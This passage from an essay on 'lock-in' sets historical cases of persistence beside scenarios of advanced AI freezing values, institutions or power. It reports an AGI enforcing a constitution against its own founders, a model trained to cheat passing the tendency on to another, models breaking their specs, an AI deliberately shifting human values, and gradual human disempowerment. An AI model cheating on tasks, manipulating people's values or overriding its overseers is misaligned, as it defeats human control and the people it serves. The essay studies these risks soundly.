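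In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly surveyed 25 studies and found that simple checks for spatial trends typically reduced the estimated effects by more than half. Conley and Kelly applied stricter checks to 30 results. They added a flexible function of location to each regression to absorb broad geographical patterns. They also divided the places into a few large regions, usually four, and calculated margins of error from the differences between regions. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at the 10 per cent level.

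Voigtländer and Voth's result was one of those additional two. Conley and Kelly retested the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote, which originally had a p-value of 0.012, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce a result at least as strong about 1.2 per cent of the time. Allowing for a simple trend across the map left the p-value unchanged. The full correction raised it to 0.07, and a further check using three to five regions put it between 0.09 and 0.12. Their most conservative method, which estimates the effect separately in each region, gave a range that included zero.

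Voigtländer and Voth had anticipated part of the criticism. They compared each town that had a medieval pogrom with the two nearest towns that had none, usually about 20 miles away. A trend running across Germany can't easily explain differences between towns this close together. Pogroms in the 1920s were still about 8 percentage points more frequent in the towns with a medieval pogrom, and the Nazi vote was still more than 1 point higher. In 1928, for example, the Nazis won 8.1 per cent of the vote in Wertheim, which had a medieval pogrom, and 1.6 per cent in Königheim, which is 6.4 miles away and had none.

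The comparison deals less well with resemblance among neighbouring towns. The 235 towns with pogroms were matched with only 90 others, so each of those 90 appeared in about five comparisons on average, and one unusual town could affect several results. However, Conley and Kelly retested only the 1928 vote, not the attacks of the 1920s or the comparison of neighbours. They warn that a weakness in one regression doesn't imply that the others in the same paper are equally weak.

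A second reply is that a real effect of moderate size can easily fail the test, because with only four regions the t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 rather than about 2. Conley and Kelly accept this, writing that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial and that we can't tell which from the available data. So their test gives no reason to think medieval hatred left no trace in the German towns. But it does make the size of the trace uncertain, and we shouldn't rest much of the case for separate kinds of lock-in on a gap of 1.3 percentage points in an election.

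The criticism directly affects only this one of the historical cases here. No one has used a regression to date the decline of the royal veto or the spread of Confucian examinations. The studies of old families in China and Florence are not among the 30, and they compare families rather than places. The Chinese results could still have a version of the problem if the old elite lived mostly in districts that are now rich, because the district might then explain their grandchildren's incomes.

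### The grandchildren of China's old elite

The Chinese Communist Party tried harder than most governments to stop families from passing on their advantages. It took land from landlords in the early 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 it closed schools and universities and attacked traditional culture. Five economists used archives, surveys and census data to find out whether the old elite recovered.

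*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the study, found that the revolutions had made the population more equal and culturally more alike in the short run, but the old pattern of inequality then returned. The revised version, *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020), reported that almost half a century after the revolutions, people whose grandparents had belonged to the elite earned 16 per cent more than people from other families and had completed over 11 per cent more years of schooling.

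Since the state had destroyed much of the elite's property, inherited wealth can hardly be the whole explanation. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that networks of relatives had survived and could help the next generation. *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that published the study, gives the Huang family as an example. The father grew up during the revolutions, received no inheritance or formal education, and made a living extracting persimmon oil. His son collected rubbish as a child, won a place at a prestigious university, founded GOME Electronics and became one of the richest men in China. One such extraordinary career proves little, but it illustrates the kind of recovery behind the study's averages.

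This case differs from the others because a powerful government pushed the families' position down and it came back. In the comparison between a ball on a level floor and a heated room, the old elite resembles the room. Something in these families actively restored their standing, so the absence of forces for change can't explain why it lasted. The recovery also needed the right conditions, since education and contacts were worth much more after the government reopened universities and permitted private business. If the Cultural Revolution had lasted another fifty years, the families might have had little left to hand down.

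The old elite's relative status outlasted the old institutions, as did some of the values that helped families recover it, but the elite's power did not. A surgeon whose grandfather owned half a village may earn more than her colleagues, but she doesn't govern them. The old elite never regained control of the state, and the party that dispossessed it still rules.

### Florentine fortunes, 1427–2011

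*Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, by the economists Barone and Mocetti (2021), compares people who lived in Florence six centuries apart, long enough to test whether advantages can last through many changes of government. It uses surnames to match everyone in the city's detailed records from 1427 with people living there in 2011. The economists call the later group "pseudo-descendants" because a shared surname doesn't prove descent.

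In 1427 Florence was a republic in which a few rich families had most of the influence. The Medici came to dominate it and later ruled as dukes. Florence then passed to a branch of the Habsburgs, Napoleon's France, the kingdom of Italy, Mussolini and the present republic. Barone and Mocetti found that some economic advantage had survived all of these changes. The elasticity of descendants' earnings with respect to their ancestors' was about 0.04, so a family whose ancestors earned 10 per cent more can expect to earn about 0.4 per cent more today. If its ancestors earned ten times as much, it can expect to earn about 10 per cent more (10^0.04 ≈ 1.1).

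Such a small figure is surprising only because the period is so long. In the simplest model of social mobility, children inherit a fraction *b* of their parents' advantage and earlier ancestors have no separate effect, so after *n* generations the remaining fraction is:

bⁿ

If *b* is 0.5, a fairly high figure for a modern country, about one part in a million remains after twenty generations. For 0.04 to remain, *b* would have to be about 0.85. Barone and Mocetti noted in a 2016 version of their paper that their estimate was much higher than traditional models predict.

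One explanation is that *b* used to be higher. Barone and Mocetti suggest that society before industrialisation was almost immobile. If *b* was 0.95 for sixteen generations and 0.55 for the last four, the result is again about 0.04 (0.95¹⁶ × 0.55⁴). On these invented numbers, the advantage shrank more in the last four generations than in the first sixteen, even though Florence changed rulers several times in the earlier period. Changes in the economy could therefore matter more to old fortunes than changes of regime. Barone and Mocetti also think grandparents and earlier ancestors may have a direct effect, for instance through property or connections that skip a generation.

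They found that real wealth persisted more strongly than earnings. According to VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*, a summary of the research, people today are also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if their surname was more common in the same profession in 1427. Professions that control who may enter them could stay in families whether a duke, a king or a president ruled.

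The matching misses families that left Florence or lost their surname before 2011, and poor families may have been more likely to do either. Barone and Mocetti say that their results hold up when they allow for this kind of selection and for the quality of the matches. Even if they are right, an elasticity of 0.04 is small, and most of the income differences between Florentines today have nothing to do with 1427. Wealth and political influence went together in 1427. By 2011 that wealth was still faintly linked to income, but a rich surname no longer gave anyone a say in governing the city.

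### None of them was permanent

All of these survivors are weaker than anything writers on the long-term future mean by lock-in. Confucianism lost its official standing after about two thousand years. The Crown disappeared for eleven years and returned with less authority. The pattern of antisemitism in German towns faded wherever many newcomers arrived. The Chinese families have kept their advantage for only two generations since the revolutions, and in Florence little of the original advantage is left. While they lasted, some of these features would still count as locked in under Formation Research's definition, but probably not under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's.

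We therefore have to infer how extreme persistence would work from ordinary cases, and we could be wrong. A chain of parents teaching children may hold for twenty generations and still break in the next thousand. An office may last a thousand years because it adapts, but to last a million it might have to prevent all adaptation. We can learn from ordinary cases that values, institutions and power have depended on different supports so far, but anything able to last for millions of years might depend on others.

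These cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because something lasted for a surprisingly long time while something else didn't. Historians have less reason to write about the many places where a dynasty, its laws and its morality vanished together. A list of such cases therefore doesn't show how often values, institutions and power outlast one another. Finding that out would require comparing rates across a large sample of societies chosen without regard to what survived in them.

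### Would they come apart in a quieter world?

A defender of the view that lock-in is one phenomenon can accept all these cases and still has a good reply, which is that values, institutions and power outlasted one another while forces for change were active. Conquest removed Chinese dynasties and spared Confucianism because conquest happens to be harder on rulers than on creeds. If nobody had been able to conquer or overthrow the Song dynasty, it might still be ruling today with its Confucian morality intact, and no one would cite it as evidence that power and values are separate. On this view, we should expect such separations as long as some of these forces are at work, and they are not evidence about a world in which all of the forces had stopped.

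This is the best answer to the historical evidence, and no historical case can refute it, because no society has ever been free of conquest, death, invention, rebellion and argument at once. It also fits most of the cases, since conquest, rebellion or revolution brought down the Chinese dynasties, the old Chinese elite's institutions and most of the regimes in Germany and Florence.

The history of the Crown fits less well. The monarchy lost much of its power after 1714 without a successful invasion or revolution. Ministers came to depend on the House of Commons, parties organised, and reformers argued for a wider franchise. Fear of unrest helped the reformers, especially in 1832, so the change wasn't purely a matter of persuasion. But a Britain safe from foreign armies and armed rebels could still have kept its Crown while power moved elsewhere. Ordinary politics would also have to end to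 prevent an institution from outlasting its power in this way.

Mass migration broke the link with the past in the German towns, and migration might not end at the same time as conquest. If conquest ended first, rulers might be secure for centuries while newcomers kept changing local attitudes. The reply would then be true only of the final state, and anyone making decisions during those centuries would still find that rulers and values behaved differently.

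The Chinese families also show that a feature able to restore itself can survive a direct attack, so the reply is strongest where a feature lasted only because nothing disturbed it. The last column of the following table gives the cause of the change in each case. That cause would have to stop for the reply to apply.

| Case | What lasted | What changed | Measure | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
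| Confucianism in imperial China | Official morality, with the imperial office and bureaucracy | Ruling dynasties | About 2,000 years of official standing, with interruptions | Conquest and rebellion |
| The British Crown | A hereditary office and many of its legal forms | Who decides, and the values that justify it | No refusal of assent to a bill since 1708 | Civil war and revolution at first, then parliamentary politics |
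| German towns, 1348–1938 | Differences in hostility to Jews | States, rulers and often religion | 1920s pogroms in 8.2% of towns with a medieval pogrom and 1.1% of the others | War, revolution and the Reformation; migration weakened the hostility's link with the past |
| China's old elite | Relative status, and values handed down in families | Property system and ruling group | Grandchildren earn 16% more and have over 11% more schooling | Revolution |
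| Florence, 1427–2011 | A small part of families' economic advantage | Republics, dukes, kings and foreign rulers | Earnings elasticity of about 0.04 | Invasion, revolution and Italian unification |

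## Could advanced AI freeze one of the three and leave the others open?

In every historical case where values, institutions or power outlasted one another, some forces for change were still at work. To find out whether one could stay fixed while the others changed once those forces had gone, we have to turn to scenarios about advanced AI. These are thought experiments, so we can't use them to judge what is likely, but we can use them to work out whether fixing one of the three would require fixing the others. Most writers start from the same scenario, in which all three are fixed together.

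### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill sets out the scenario in his Forethought essay. A hegemon emerges after the arrival of AGI and wants to keep some constitution in force for ever. It could do so in four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, look out for attempts to build disloyal robots, and consult the AGI in doubtful cases.
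3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time to check that the working systems, which learn and change, still have their old goals.

He compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The first step depends on solving the alignment problem, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A hegemon could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could spend years examining them. A founder might also accept an AGI that shared most but not all of his values, if the alternative was a long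 line of human heirs who might share fewer.

The text also has to be clear. AI companies already write "model specs", documents that set out how their chatbots should behave. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compared how different models responded to more than 300,000 generated scenarios. In over 70,000 of them, some models favoured a value that others opposed. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, they broke their specs 5 to 13 times as often, which the researchers attribute to gaps, contradictions and ambiguities in the specs. A constitution meant to last a million years would have to cover far more cases that its drafters hadn't foreseen.

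Storage is much easier. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it will get the digit wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will get the digit wrong about once in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor would destroy every copy in the same building, so the copies have to be far apart.

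Perfect storage doesn't prevent drift, because an AGI in use has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values. The stored original knows nothing about the present, so somebody must brief it, and the briefing could sway its verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest waking many copies and giving each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. An institution that feared drift enough could also halt all technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose, but then it might not leave Earth before the expanding Sun makes it uninhabitable.

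They consider the arguments about storage and defence against rivals solid. They are less certain that AGI systems would stay aligned, because they can't show that they have identified every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve it by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere. They are judging what is feasible, and discuss only briefly whether anyone would choose it.

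This scenario locks in institutions because the constitution keeps its form. It locks in values because the most powerful actor, the AGI, never changes its goals, whatever the citizens come to believe. It locks in power because the AGI is a successor that the hegemon chose. The founders might change their minds a year later, but the AGI would still enforce their earlier decision against them.

Values, institutions and power freeze together in this case because of what the AGI enforces, so the case alone doesn't show that lock-in is one phenomenon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's examples of goals an AGI could preserve include making decisions democratically, revering a particular religion, and doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. The following table shows what would happen in Maren if the Council gave an AGI different instructions.

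| What the AGI enforces | Rule of the nine families | Charter | Creed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole present order | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Whatever the nine families currently want | Fixed | Open to change by the families | Open to change by the families |
| The charter, amended to require free elections to the Council | Open | Fixed | Open |
| The rule that loyalty to elders comes first, whoever governs | Open | Open | Fixed |

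### A ruler who can still change his mind

An AGI that obeys a ruler's current orders locks in his power but lets values change if he changes his mind. An AGI built to do what he wanted at fifty would lock in the values he held then, and would overrule him at seventy if he had mellowed.

MacAskill doubts that a dictator would make much use of this freedom, partly because he would face little debate, and partly because the people who tend to win absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Still, dictators do change their minds. Mao changed his so often that his deputies struggled to keep up, and if he had not aged, he might have gone on doing so for centuries.

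The combination of fixed power and open values would probably not last forever, because the ruler could give up power or order his AGI to enforce his present views permanently. Nobody knows how a person with unlimited time and no equals would think. But even a tiny yearly chance of his giving that order would add up over a million years, like the yearly risk to Maren's families, and he might be unable to reverse it.

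A ruler who staffed his government with copies of himself could fix the regime's values and the group in power but leave the top position open. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some human goals concern oneself, so copies of the same person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A Politburo of Stalins might agree completely about communism and the need for a single leader, while each member thought that he should be the leader.

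### Rules that leave the outcome open

An AGI could guarantee free elections in Maren by counting the votes, protecting the candidates and making sure the winners take office. The nine families could still lose their seats and a new majority could drop the creed, so the rules would be fixed while power and values remained open.

But suppose three-quarters of the voters choose to abolish elections. If the AGI complies, the institution lasts only until the first such vote. If it refuses, it locks in one value, that people must be able to vote. So fixed rules can't leave values completely open, because they contain some values themselves. The loss may be small, and most people would accept it, but the AGI's makers have to decide which values the rules should contain.

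They also have to decide how the AGI should interpret those rules when society changes. If the founders never considered whether digital minds should vote, an AGI that consults its original version will get an answer based on the founders' idea of democracy. The safeguards against drift could then block the moral change that the elections were supposed to allow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution that stays open to voting or reflection might need some of the same procedures as one that locks in specific values, but would have to avoid the parts that prevent progress. No one has yet worked out a design that prevents drift and still allows moral progress.

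A treaty could separate the three without a hegemon. MacAskill describes two countries that agree to make all their military and police AIs obey a treaty. Each would need to verify the other's systems, probably by reading the AIs' goals directly from their internal workings, which he thinks future techniques could in principle allow. Both countries might want the treaty to avoid the losses of conflict. The treaty would be a fixed institution, but it would cover only relations between the two countries. They could go on changing their governments and moralities, as long as neither secretly built forces outside the agreement.

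### A shared morality without a ruler

Values could also freeze because people choose what their successors will believe. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences someone has designed, and he thinks parents might eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could use this technology to create subjects who sincerely approve of him, and would then need no secret police. Values could freeze in a free society too if parents and companies all prefer successors who accept the morality of the day, because that morality would pass unchanged to the next generation.

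Small errors in transmission would add up over many generations. If each generation kept 99 per cent of its predecessor's values, 37 per cent would remain after a hundred generations. At 99.99 per cent, 99 per cent would remain by then, and the share would take ten thousand generations to fall to 37 per cent. Maren's schools are unlikely to achieve either rate, but software can be copied almost perfectly.

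Politics could stay lively in such a society. People could compete for office, rewrite their constitution and disagree about which policies would work. They might even disagree about new moral questions, since two people with the same principles can apply them differently to an unfamiliar case.

This lock-in is vulnerable because nobody enforces the uniformity. If one community in a hundred lets its children think for themselves, some of those children may develop other values, and if they gain influence the lock-in fails. It would hold only if almost everyone designed their successors to conform, or if those who didn't could never become powerful. Nobody knows whether most parents would want children who couldn't disagree with them.

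Adults might also lock in their own convictions. MacAskill gives the example of a zealot who chooses to become so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his mind. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they abhor views their community condemns. Someone could even make a preference self-preserving, by choosing to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. Such changes would be easiest for digital people, because an engineer could edit the code or numbers that store their beliefs. Making them in biological people would require a far better understanding of the brain.

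If everyone does this, each person's values freeze, but society's values may not. Imagine ten sects in Maren, each certain of a different faith. No believer ever converts, yet the country's laws change whenever another sect wins control of the Council. Because believers never change their minds, it matters more which sect holds power. Self-modification would lock in the country's values only if one sect, or several with similar values, kept power. MacAskill's own worry is about people who fix their beliefs and then hold power for an extremely long time.

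### Owners of star systems

In the space settlement scenarios, ownership freezes. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first holds one can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill considers several ways of dividing them up. "Finders keepers" would give them to whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would give them to the richest. A more principled scheme could still go wrong if its principles were mistaken. Owners might later sell their systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

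The division could come soon after the arrival of very advanced AI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

Suppose a thousand owners divide the galaxy. None rules the others, but each decides what happens in its own territory. One may run a democracy and another a monastery, and either may change its mind. The division of territory is fixed, but institutions and values remain open within each territory.

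However, defence against other star systems doesn't protect an owner from the inhabitants of its own, who could rebel and take control. To stay in power, each owner would also have to prevent rebellion at home, perhaps with loyal robots. Ownership would be the most stable part of this future, but only if attackers never overcame the defenders' advantage. No one knows whether star systems are easy to defend, and MacAskill says only that it's plausible.

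### Could values narrow with nobody in charge?

In all of these scenarios, someone deliberately locks something in, but values might also narrow as a by-product of people using the same AI systems. Researchers have begun to test this possibility. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to their users, and then learn them again from what the users write. Over time, a population might become very confident in false beliefs.

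Their mathematical model works roughly like a hundred people trying to estimate the depth of a lake. Each person takes imperfect measurements and consults an AI adviser whose only information is what the hundred have told it. They treat the adviser's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report back with more confidence than they should have, and the adviser passes that overconfidence on to everyone else.

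Whether the error grows depends on how much the people and the adviser trust each other. Let *n* be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group locks in a false belief if:

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With a hundred people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. At a value of 1.1, recycled confidence grows by 10 per cent every two rounds. The information from new measurements grows only at a steady rate, so the recycled confidence eventually swamps it. The group becomes certain of a depth that reflects chance errors in its earliest measurements.

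A "false" belief here is any belief that isn't exactly right, so the group's estimate of the depth might be off by only an inch. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people may trust each source less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of humans would work against the false belief. The lake example also involves a question with a true answer, and people dispute whether moral questions have one.

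They next ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both a hundred people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with real opinions from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. One topic was whether history would judge the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure by her own ideals because she didn't step down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round the authority read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people revised their views. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In the Ginsburg case, two opposing camps had merged after 200 rounds. But the experimenters told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so their agreement isn't surprising.

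The most interesting evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a site that mirrored ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues extracted over five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, in which broad groups divide into more specific concepts. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of five million concepts, a score of 1 means that a typical pair shares no branch smaller than the whole tree, and a score of 0.5 means that it shares a branch of only about 2,200 concepts. Most of their tests used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

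Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend on the days the site switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they had data for. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred.

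Even if the chatbots caused the drops, what people type to a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe, and a range of topics that has narrowed may still change. Most of these users also had little power, so a narrowing among them wouldn't by itself be a global value lock-in.

### Personal assistants and institutions

A personal assistant could slow moral change without making everyone alike. Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values and then, by being helpful and convincing, pull them back towards the values they used to have. In the simplest version, *V* stands for a person's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would suit current social conditions:

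rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how fast the person adapts to society, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. If conditions drift at a constant speed *v*, the person ends up trailing behind them by:

v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the default settings for their simulations (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), a person with no assistant trails by 0.04 units. An assistant with an influence of 0.1 doubles the gap to 0.08, and one with an influence of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. But once the gap has settled, the person's values move just as fast as before, so an assistant of this kind keeps people permanently behind without stopping moral change.

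Tomašev and colleagues get a stronger effect when they let social conditions, including institutions, respond to what people value. People hold back institutions, and slower institutions give people less reason to change, a pattern the researchers call "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as fast as people adapt to society, and λ is still 0.1, conditions drift at half the speed they would if people's values had no effect on them. Assistants with an influence of 0.1 reduce this to a third, and those with an influence of 0.5 to a seventh. So in this version values and institutions slow down together, though neither stops. The model doesn't include rulers, so we can't use it to judge whether power would slow down too.

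As a remedy, they propose an assistant that weakens its influence when its user falls out of step with society and updates its picture of the user faster. This assumes that society is moving in a good direction. If society is abandoning human rights, an assistant that holds people to their old values might protect something worth keeping, and the researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The model also leaves out births and deaths, so it applies only to periods shorter than a generation.

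An AI system might also change people's values on purpose, without controlling anything. Katja Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that people's tastes and customs have always shifted, for instance from opera and delicate etiquette to rock'n'roll. An AI with unusual values might therefore spread them a little instead of waiting for a chance to take over the world. Grace infers that powerful attempts to change human values might come well before any AI could take over. She calls this only a thought, and adds that the result might be harmless or even good for both sides. A commenter on the EA Forum thought it would depend on how "grabby" the AI's values were. An AI content with plenty of red stripes in the world would do little damage, but one that wanted people to spend all their time making stripes would be a problem.

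In Grace's argument, values change while power stays open, but the new values are not yet locked in. If one AI can shift people's values so easily, a second could shift them again. The values would freeze only if the first AI, or someone else, then made people much harder to persuade.

### Old rules for new machines

The documents that govern AI systems could last longer than their writers intend. OpenAI means its model spec to apply only zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to the constitution for its model Claude. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) argues that the behaviour these documents prescribe may carry over to much more powerful systems.

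One reason is that companies train new models partly on text produced by old ones. In an experiment described in the essay, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks. They then trained a second model on the first model's reasoning, using only the attempts in which it didn't cheat, and the second model still picked up a tendency to cheat.

People also get used to how a model behaves. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because users were attached to it, and software firms build products that rely on a model refusing certain requests. Inside a company, any major revision of the spec means getting lawyers, engineers and managers to agree again, and giving up a text that billions of conversations have already tested. If AI systems began to improve themselves within weeks, overworked staff might simply keep the existing spec at each step. A system far more capable than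 any human could then end up following rules written for a chatbot without anyone having decided that it should.

The essay offers these as plausible mechanisms and doesn't measure any of them. Forethought expects that developers could easily train away a specific habit once they noticed it, but that broad attitudes would be harder to change. Users' habits restrict only existing uses. To keep specs changeable, the essay recommends that companies write and test alternatives in advance. It also recommends particular care at "wet cement" moments, before a standard is established. For example, there is no established standard today for how an AI agent should treat people other than its user.

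A sticky spec would freeze part of an institution and some of the values written into it, while control of the companies and governments that use the AI could still change. It might even help keep power open. If the public knows that chatbots favour no politician or company, an owner who demanded one loyal to him would be visibly breaking an accepted rule, and voters or customers could punish him, though only as long as he needed their votes or money.

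## How does the freezing of one lead to the freezing of the others?

Even if values, institutions and power can each freeze alone, freezing one may soon help freeze the others. A group that expects to rule for decades has time to rewrite the constitution, and a constitution that lasts for decades influences what schools teach. Each of the three can affect the other two, which makes six links. The evidence is much better for some links than for others, and several can loosen a feature as well as freeze it.

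### Six links

The link from power to institutions is the easiest to observe, because whoever wins a war or a revolution usually writes the rules. Maren's families wrote their charter this way, and new leaders in the Soviet Union and China tended to bring in new constitutions. But writing rules is different from freezing them. Politicians often make a constitution hard to amend because they fear losing office. A ruler whose power is secure has the means to freeze institutions, but he lacks this motive and may prefer rules that he can change whenever he likes.

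Rulers can also fix values, mainly by destroying the alternatives. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people over twenty years, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill also describes how Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and how Elizabeth I reversed her policy a few years later, outlawing the Mass and executing scores of Catholics. There is strong evidence that rulers can wipe out a small sect or replace an official creed, but less evidence that they can make a creed outlast them.

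Institutions protect rulers by determining who may hold office. Because Maren's Council fills its own vacancies, the nine families can keep their seats without winning another war. However, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that elites can keep control even after the formal rules change, by using money, patronage or violence to make up for lost legal rights. Landowners in the American South, for example, kept much of their power after the abolition of slavery. Conversely, a ruler can lose power while the formal rules stay much the same, as British monarchs did.

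Institutions also affect values, because people get used to what the rules require of them and governments run schools. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, cite research on Italian cities that won their independence in the Middle Ages. Self-government in these cities seems to have built civic habits that later generations, and people who moved there, also acquired. Several studies support such an effect, but they disagree about whether good institutions strengthen or weaken the corresponding values.

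Values help rulers keep power in two ways. Subjects who think their rulers have a right to rule are easier to govern, and rulers who care strongly about something want to stay in office to protect it. MacAskill notes that almost any set of values gives people a reason to hold on to power. A liberal and a fascist might each think it reckless to risk the other side taking over in the distant future. Caplan's account of the Soviet Union's last years suggests what can happen when rulers lose their convictions. But some values make power harder to keep. If nearly everyone in a country firmly believes that governments should leave after losing an election, freezing that belief would help prevent power from being frozen.

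The idea that values affect institutions is old. Machiavelli wrote that a political order could be good while its citizens were good and become terrible once they turned bad. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that where people treat bribery and favouritism as ordinary ways of getting things done, those practices help a corrupt system persist. Bisin, Rubin and colleagues (2024), in *Culture, Institutions & the Long Divergence*, built a model in which the values people pass on reinforce a state's development towards either theocracy or secular rule. These arguments and models make the link plausible, but they don't measure how strong it has been.

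### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks a short hold on power could grow into an endless one, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government forms, and its leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in office for 10 years. During that time they find ways to make a further 20 years very likely, and in those 20 years they prepare for another 40. Each method only has to keep them in power until they find a better one.

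The doubling makes a long hold on power much more likely. Suppose each period carries a 5 per cent chance of failure. Leaders who can renew their hold for only ten years at a time must succeed a hundred times to last a thousand years, and their chance of doing so is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If each period is twice as long as the one before, they need only seven successes to last 10 + 20 + 40 + … + 640 = 1,270 years, and their chance is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. They would have a 42 per cent chance of achieving the seventeen successes needed to last more than a million years.

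A limited lock-in can also lead to a broader one. MacAskill suggests that a group might at first only secure its hold on power, and start to fix particular laws later. Or the whole world might commit to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead to a much more thorough lock-in. One kind of lock-in would follow another, even if nobody had planned this. He infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make anything permanent.

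Each step might seem reasonable to the people taking it. If rapid progress in AI makes biological weapons widely accessible, a government may introduce mass surveillance to stop attacks, and the same surveillance would help it find its opponents. Leaders who expect to live for centuries would also have more to gain from staying in office. Self-interest would be enough to make them want the existing order to continue, even if they had no ideology.

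The example assumes that each period of security produces even more security. That has rarely happened so far, and Sandberg found that the risk to dictators eventually rises again. New technology might change this, but MacAskill offers his figures as an illustration and doesn't estimate how likely the doubling is.

A small political opening can also lead to a larger one, just as a short entrenchment can lead to a longer one. Bisin and Verdier cite the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who found that most of the transitions to democracy he classified resulted from miscalculation. In several of them, a ruler began a partial reform and then couldn't stop it. Gorbachev lost control of his reforms in much the same way.

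### Gradual disempowerment

Escape velocity requires leaders who want to stay in power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans might permanently lose power without anyone seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they couldn't function without them. People can steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but the systems' need for human labour and thought may matter more. If AI replaced people in most roles, both kinds of influence would weaken.

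In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms need people both to make their products and to buy them. If AI systems did almost all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A firm that insisted on human decision-makers would probably lose business to faster competitors.

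Ideas have also needed people to survive. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited how harmful creeds could become. AI systems that create, select and pass on ideas might keep such a creed going without human believers.

States have relied on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. If AIs also replaced the state's soldiers and police, there would be no humans in those roles to refuse its orders.

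A system that protects people from another can gain power over them itself. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would be politically weaker because they would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain more control over what they read and hear. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence both laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

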